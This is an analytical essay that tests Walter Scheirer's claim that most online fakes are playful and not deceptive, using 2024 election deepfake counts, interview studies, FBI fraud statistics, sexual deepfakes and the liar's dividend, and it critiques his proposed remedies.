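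Scheirer's example of the power of obvious fakes is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He told IEEE Spectrum that Trump's people set out to make pictures that looked like the parody already popular online but spread "a more serious political message". He believes this is why they were so successful. This plausibly explains why the pictures spread, but showing that they won votes would require comparing voters who saw them with similar voters who didn't.

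In the book, Scheirer calls these pictures "clearly fake visual disinformation". The phrase makes sense if the picture and its message are separate things. An obvious fake can deceive, because a viewer can know that the picture is a montage and still believe a false accusation in the caption.

Some fakes make no factual claim. Researchers writing for LSE (2025) discuss an AI-generated picture of the British politician Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab. They think it unlikely that anyone would mistake it for a photograph. It works as a signal about politics, race and sexuality, and people can use it to rally others who feel the same way. This supports Scheirer's view that many fakes are meant to express something rather than to deceive, though what this one expresses isn't especially pleasant.

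Two years before the book, Scheirer drew a darker conclusion from much the same observations. *Meme Warfare* (Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger, 2021) warns that social media companies mainly use text analysis to catch harmful posts, and so will miss disinformation in photographs, videos, recordings and memes. Its subtitle says countermeasures should focus on "popular, not perfect, fakes".

Its opening, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that deepfakes hadn't swayed the 2020 US election and that cruder material can be far more effective. One example is a viral video that seemed to show Joe Biden wearing a wire during a debate, when the "wire" was a crease in his shirt. The video could mislead people without any alteration, so a count of altered images would leave it out.

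In 2021, Scheirer and his co-authors presented popular memes as a threat that needed new AI systems, and in 2023 he presented them mostly as storytelling. Both can be true if most memes are jokes and a minority are propaganda. He has also told the University of Notre Dame that the spread of obviously fake content is "more concerning" to him than the perfect fake. But supporting a claim about "most" fakes requires knowing how large that minority is, and neither the article's warning nor the book's optimism is based on a measurement of it.

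### Counts and interviews from the 2024 elections

The closest thing to a count is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They classed a case as deceptive if, for example, somebody had used AI to show a candidate saying something they never said. They classed parody, openly used AI translation and unintentional chatbot errors as non-deceptive.

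Half the cases, 39 of 78, involved no intent to deceive. An earlier version of the essay said that "most" AI use wasn't deceptive, but the authors corrected it. Leaving out four financial scams raises the share to 39 of 74, or 53 per cent.

Only half of the fakes were not meant to deceive, which is well short of what Scheirer's thesis suggests, and few of those were playful. The largest group was campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to greet voters. Outside campaigns, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

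On the other hand, a database of this kind records what journalists thought worth reporting. A silly picture that someone makes for a group chat won't be in it, so the real share of jokes is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

Counting only AI fakes also misses most of the deception. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes, made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI content in known misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Scheirer is right that sophisticated forgeries are a small part of the problem, but this crude edit was neither obvious nor playful. These ratios come from people who look for misinformation, so they describe deceivers'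 methods but can't show what share of all fakes deceive.

Interviews give a better idea of why people make fakes. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues spoke to 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The interviewees included fact-checkers and, in India, influencers and political consultants who made the material. The researchers concluded that deception was neither the main reason people used AI nor the main way it had an effect. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told them that Indians were using deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes.

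The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with labels or a cartoonish style, to reduce their legal and reputational risks. This motive is more practical than a love of myth, and it could change if the risks did. Creators also have a reason to tell researchers that their work is persuasion rather than deception.

The Taiwanese interviewees saw deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain political narratives appear online. Such an effort fits neither side of Scheirer's distinction well. AI can reword the same message many times so that the copies look like posts from different people. Each post may be an opinion with nothing false in it, but together the posts mislead readers about how many people hold that opinion.

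### Cheaper and better fakes

Some deepfakes can now be made quickly and cheaply, which weakens an older reassurance about them. The New Atlantis argued that propagandists didn't bother with deepfakes because they needed expensive hardware, skilled engineers and weeks of training. But in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact, the New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

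Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that cost never limited deception. They estimated that someone could have made each of the 39 deceptive examples without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In their view, people accept false material because it suits what they already believe, and the hard part is getting it in front of them. If so, cheaper tools won't necessarily raise the share of fakes that deceive. They still make deception easier to attempt, and Daepp and colleagues write that most people can no longer distinguish AI-generated text, audio and images from real content.

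Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) reports that by March 2026, fake images were appearing with virtually every global news event. One purported to show the dead sex offender Jeffrey Epstein walking in Tel Aviv. Hebrew speakers pointed out that the road signs were gibberish, but the post drew over 3 million views. If Scheirer's students repeated their search today, they would very likely find more realistic fakes than they did in the 2010s.

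The Epstein picture also shows that counting fakes is different from counting the people who see them. If a sample contained that picture and a thousand memes with fifty views each, the memes would make up nearly all of the sample, but the picture would have sixty times their combined audience. Most fakes could be jokes while most views went to deceptions, or the reverse.

Governments now use openly fake material too. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the White House posted footage of air strikes cut together with clips from the video game *Wii Sports*, according to the student publication Xpress Magazine. The editing was obvious, so a simple count of deceptive and non-deceptive fakes would include the video as support for Scheirer's view. But participatory fakery is supposed to be made by ordinary people for one another, and a government made this video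 to promote a war.

### AI pictures made for advertising money

Much AI-generated material is neither playful nor straightforwardly deceptive. People mass-produce pictures, videos and articles, usually called slop, because views bring in advertising money. Suppose someone runs a page that posts a hundred AI pictures a day of lonely old men beside wonderful wooden sculptures. The owner isn't sharing a joke, and he doesn't need anyone to believe the men are real as long as people stop scrolling, though he has no reason to correct anyone who believes it.

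This is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit, since the owner doesn't care whether the pictures are true. Scheirer kept memes out of that category partly because they carry more information, but that argument is hard to apply to sculpture pictures posted in such large numbers.

Bulk production complicates any claim about "most" fakes. One person with an image generator can make more pictures in a week than thousands of people make by hand, so filler could come to outnumber both jokes and lies even if people joke and lie as much as before. Scheirer's claim is therefore easier to defend if it counts people rather than pictures, since most people who make fakes may well be playing even if most of the fakes come from someone who isn't.

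## If most fakes are not meant to deceive, are they harmless?

No, a fake can hurt someone without fooling anyone, and fakes that do deceive can cause serious damage even if they are rare. In the spring of 2023, according to Nautilus, a fabricated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly alarmed Wall Street before people looked at it closely. The many harmless fakes online wouldn't have helped anyone who sold shares because of it.

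A woman whose face someone has pasted into a pornographic video suffers even if every viewer knows the video is edited. So knowing what share of fakes deceive people isn't enough to decide how much to worry about them. Scheirer's separate argument on that question relies mainly on earlier scares.

### Fears that come and go

According to the publisher's abstract of chapter 8, Scheirer believes that there is less to fear from online fakes than "many initially assumed" and that the future "looks pretty good". He thinks some of the new online subcultures have done a great deal of good offline.

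How bold Scheirer's claim is depends on what people had assumed. In chapter 1, he gives as an example of alarmism a 2017 Pew Research Center report that, he says, likened the internet to a weapon of mass destruction. Online fakes could be much less dangerous than such a weapon and still ruin lives.

Scheirer's evidence is a cycle that, according to Beasley, he kept finding in internet history. A new technology arrives, people panic, the catastrophe doesn't come and the panic fades. It happened with Photoshop in the 1990s and in 2021 with the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting.

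Political deepfakes seemed to fit the pattern when the book came out. The New Atlantis collects alarmed headlines from 2019, including one in Politico about lawmakers bracing for a "swarm" of deepfakes in 2020. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) quotes a similar warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, and remarks that the danger "always seems just around the corner". That same week, Nautilus published an interview in which Scheirer said that deepfakes had neither changed an election nor led to political violence. (Optimists have this problem too. The abstract of chapter 8 also places immersive virtual worlds "just around the corner".)

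Repeated false alarms are a good reason to doubt the next one, but these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Few people ever used the metaverse, so it had little chance to cause a catastrophe. Some of the worry about Photoshop was that the idealised bodies in fashion pictures might be unhealthy for viewers. Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that this worry never resonated as much as the political one, though he considers them the same issue. It may have faded because people lost interest in the harm, rather than because the harm went away.

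In her netwars review, Grossman suggests a reason such fears might fade. Early fakes often work because people don't know they are possible, and people are more careful once they know. Nobody now would fall for the tricks of early photography, and teenagers who put filters on their own pictures look at other people's differently.

That is probably right about older technologies but may not hold for this one. In Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, says that deepfakes now evade tools he created to spot them and that he doesn't trust his own eyes. People can still adapt by examining the context, as Grossman also recommends, but looking more closely at the picture is unlikely to help.

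### Jokes among insiders

Scheirer told Beasley that the parody his lab found was often dangerous only when people outside the group it was made for misunderstood it. In his summary of the book, he calls much of the violent material in memes "more satirical than diabolical", though he leaves open whether posting it will "drag us all to hell" or make people more responsible.

In his review for the Bulwark, Dent answers with the example of the man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The killer's manifesto was full of in-jokes and misdirection, and Dent describes it as a modern and very dangerous version of the hackers' textfiles. The killer understood the anti-Muslim humour he found online very well, and he was performing for other people who understood it too.

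This is a strong counterexample because the jokes had reached their intended audience. One case can't show how often this happens or how much the jokes contributed to the murders, but it means we can't assume a joke is safe just because it stays among people who get it.

Dent lists other cases. Pizzagate, a false story about a child-abuse ring at a Washington pizzeria, brought a gunman to the restaurant. Stories that the 2020 election was stolen led to threats against election officials and the storming of the US Capitol. Many people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 died.

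These cases are evidence against Scheirer's general optimism about storytelling online, because his idea of myth is broad enough to include them, as it includes QAnon. They aren't evidence about openly fake jokes, since the people spreading the stories mostly presented them as true.

Scheirer acknowledges some of this, writing in a passage Dent quotes that people sometimes "take drastic action based on obviously false information". His example is the militia group that plotted to kidnap Michigan governor Gretchen Whitmer because of falsehoods about COVID-19. He adds that federal investigators allegedly antagonised the group's members by reinforcing their conspiracy theories instead of steering them away from trouble.

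Dent objects that Scheirer leaves out what happened next. The plot, which had grown out of false stories, led to new ones. Many people on the far right came to believe that it was entrapment, and that the government used it as a prototype for a bigger scheme to discredit Donald Trump's movement on 6 January 2021.

Even if it is true, the allegation about the investigators doesn't help Scheirer much. It would mean that agents encouraged militia members to believe false stories and made them angrier, which is what someone who worries about false stories would expect.

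### What if politics doesn't run on evidence?

Daniel Immerwahr, a historian at Northwestern University, accepts more of Scheirer's case than Dent does. *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)*, a New Yorker podcast episode about his essay in the magazine, summarises his view that political deepfakes have had little effect and that people seem to have good instincts for when somebody is deceiving them.

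But Immerwahr is troubled by the likely reason fake evidence fails. He thinks politics relies on emotion rather than evidence, and people don't need a convincing forgery to believe what they already believe. If he is right, that failure isn't very reassuring, because real evidence would fail for the same reason. A voter who ignores a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe may ignore a genuine one too.

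The publisher's page for the book quotes Immerwahr as saying there is "something bold, perhaps reckless, in preaching serenity from the volcano's edge". He grants Scheirer's point that people have always had to find ways to trust kinds of record that are easy to doctor.

Scheirer's argument about emotion applies only to persuading voters. It doesn't cover the harm to someone whose face is put into a pornographic video or who gets a phone call from a cloned voice.

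### Sexual deepfakes

Wang (2023), in *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, notes that much of the legal scholarship on deepfakes is about fake news. She quotes a scholar who thinks people focus too much on hypothetical geopolitical crises and too little on deepfake pornography, which is already a threat. A speaker in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* calls sexual deepfakes of women, shared without their consent, the clearest widespread threat at present. This is a specialist's judgement rather than a count, which would be hard to make because some victims never learn that the pictures exist.

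The cases that make the news tend to involve famous people. In January 2024, a fake video that put Taylor Swift into a pornographic scene went viral, according to the British magazine Prospect. Many viewers presumably knew it wasn't her. It was still a violation, and would have been even if the video had been labelled as fake, because somebody had used her face for other people's sexual entertainment without asking.

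Participatory fakery can do the same thing on a small scale. Suppose a boy uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph and sends it to his friends for a laugh. The image fits Scheirer's definition, since an ordinary person made it for amusement and nobody in the group chat thinks it is real. It is also abuse of the girl, who is not in the chat where everyone understands the rules.

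Scheirer could fairly reply that faking sexualised pictures is an old practice. The composite photographs in the *New York Evening Graphic* featured sexualised pictures of women so often that the paper was nicknamed "the Pornographic", according to Cardiff University. But that history is no comfort to the victims, and the boy can now make such pictures with only a phone, without the actors and staged backgrounds the *Graphic* needed.

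### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Fraudsters, who do need people to believe them, are probably a small minority of those who make fakes, but they can do a lot of damage. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's internet crime centre received just over a million complaints that year. About 2 per cent of them, 22,364, involved AI. The victims in those cases lost nearly $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint, about twice the overall average. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

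Cloned voices and faces account for only part of this, because the FBI's category also covers things like fake profiles and documents. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports just over $5 million in losses to "distress scams", in which a caller uses a relative's cloned voice to beg for money in an emergency. Businesses lost more than $30 million to schemes that used AI-written emails and cloned voices. Most of the rest, $632 million, came from investment scams, and nobody has said how much of that involved deepfakes.

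The FBI says that its AI figures may be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* goes further, reporting that investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion in all and taking the small share confirmed to involve AI as a sign that most victims can't recognise the technology. That may be true of some victims, but many scammers still succeed without AI, using a phone and a convincing story.

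A single successful fake can take more money than many smaller frauds combined. According to Prospect, Hong Kong police reported in early 2024 that an employee of a finance company had transferred $25 million after a video call with digital fakes of his chief financial officer and several colleagues. That loss was nearly five times the total from all the distress scams in the FBI's 2025 figures.

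Scheirer says the fake Zelensky video failed because too many people knew the truth. Fraudsters get around this by targeting one person and demanding money immediately, before the victim can ask anyone else.

### When people dismiss real footage

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Adam Rose, a fellow at the Starling Lab for Data Integrity, gave The American Prospect several examples from the United States, including people dismissing genuine videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers days before his fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis in 2026. Rose worries about courts as well as public opinion, since both depend on evidence that people will accept.

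A lot can depend on whether people believe a video. In February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* recounts that President Trump at first suggested the missile might not have been American, and that Iran released video as evidence that it was. In a dispute like that, anyone who dislikes what a video shows can now say it is probably AI.

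CBS News also reports Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content online is fake. Viewers who take this expert's estimate seriously have good reason to doubt everything they see, which helps people with something to hide.

These examples show that people dismiss real footage, but not how often they do it or how many others they convince. If the problem is widespread, harmless fakes may be contributing to it. Nautilus mentions a popular joke in which Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama play the video game Call of Duty together. Even people who know it is fake can learn from it that a realistic recording of a president proves very little.

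Grossman argues that fakes also do harm through waste, even when they fool no one. Data centres use energy and water to produce jokes as well as frauds. She also points to faked scientific papers, which waste public money and the time of researchers who try to build on them. She shares Scheirer's optimism about people's ability to adapt, but finds the waste depressing and, given climate change, dangerous.

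### Scheirer's remedies

Scheirer blames people rather than the medium. He told IEEE Spectrum that we should ask whether the fault lies with the technology or with "the people misusing the technology", and that the key question is whether people tell their stories "in a virtuous way". Bruggeman writes in Discourse Magazine that the book draws on Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who studies how technology relates to virtue, and that it recommends education in social norms. Ripatrazone also reports that Scheirer's closing advice is roughly to leave creativity alone and deal with the bad behaviour.

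Scheirer is wary of ever-tighter rules for social media, and told Beasley that huge global platforms will never be a reliable source of facts. But he doesn't reject regulation altogether. Grossman quotes him as saying that "we've had functional policies in the past" and can have them again. He thinks governments, not computer scientists, should decide what intervention is needed.

It is fair to blame people, but that doesn't mean the tools should be left alone. Someone who clones a voice to rob a grandmother is responsible for the robbery, but the cloning software made it easier. Teaching norms might reach the boy in the group chat, who may not have thought of his joke as abuse. It is much less likely to work on the fraudster, who already knows that families help each other in an emergency and relies on it.

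Leaving regulation to governments has its own difficulties. The American Prospect reports that more than two dozen US states have passed laws on political deepfakes, but most of them only require disclosure, and federal action looks unlikely. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says lawmakers will be "addressing yesterday's problems".

Governments also make fakes. In January 2026, a White House account posted a photograph of an African American protester in Minnesota that somebody had altered to darken her skin and show her in tears. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, reported that month that the administration intended to keep posting such material despite objections from misinformation experts. The picture is unkind to the woman in it even if it is called a meme.

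### How to tell a good myth from a bad one

In The Washington Post, Rothfeld asks what distinguishes toxic falsehoods from sustaining fictions. Scheirer advises judging fakes by the threat in their message and "not the integrity of the medium". This works well for incitement, because a call to attack a mosque is dangerous whether or not the picture above it is doctored.

Scheirer's test works less well for ambiguous jokes. Dent describes a 4chan meme from the book in which Pepe the Frog, a cartoon mascot of the online far right, helps tell a story from the point of view of the COVID-19 virus. The meme mocks people who changed their lives because of the disease. Scheirer calls it "a cathartic story" about frustration with the pandemic and attitudes to gender relations, and thinks it superficial to treat it as harmful disinformation. Dent is plainly unconvinced. Both readings could be right,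 since the same meme might cheer up one person and persuade another to ignore the virus. The test provides no way to weigh these effects against each other.

The test fails altogether for fraud. "I've had an accident, please send money" is an innocent message if your daughter sent it, but you can't tell from the words alone whether she did. The American Prospect describes a similar problem in politics. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts. The words were his, but many voters might miss the tiny label identifying the recording as fake. In both cases, people need to know whether the message or recording is genuine, which is the question Scheirer's own field of media forensics exists to answer.

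Asking people to be virtuous isn't enough to prevent harm either. Activists opposed to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, have used AI to "unmask" officers and shared the resulting faces. They presumably thought they were doing good, but the software tends to invent facial features, so the face they publish could resemble a stranger who has never worked for ICE.
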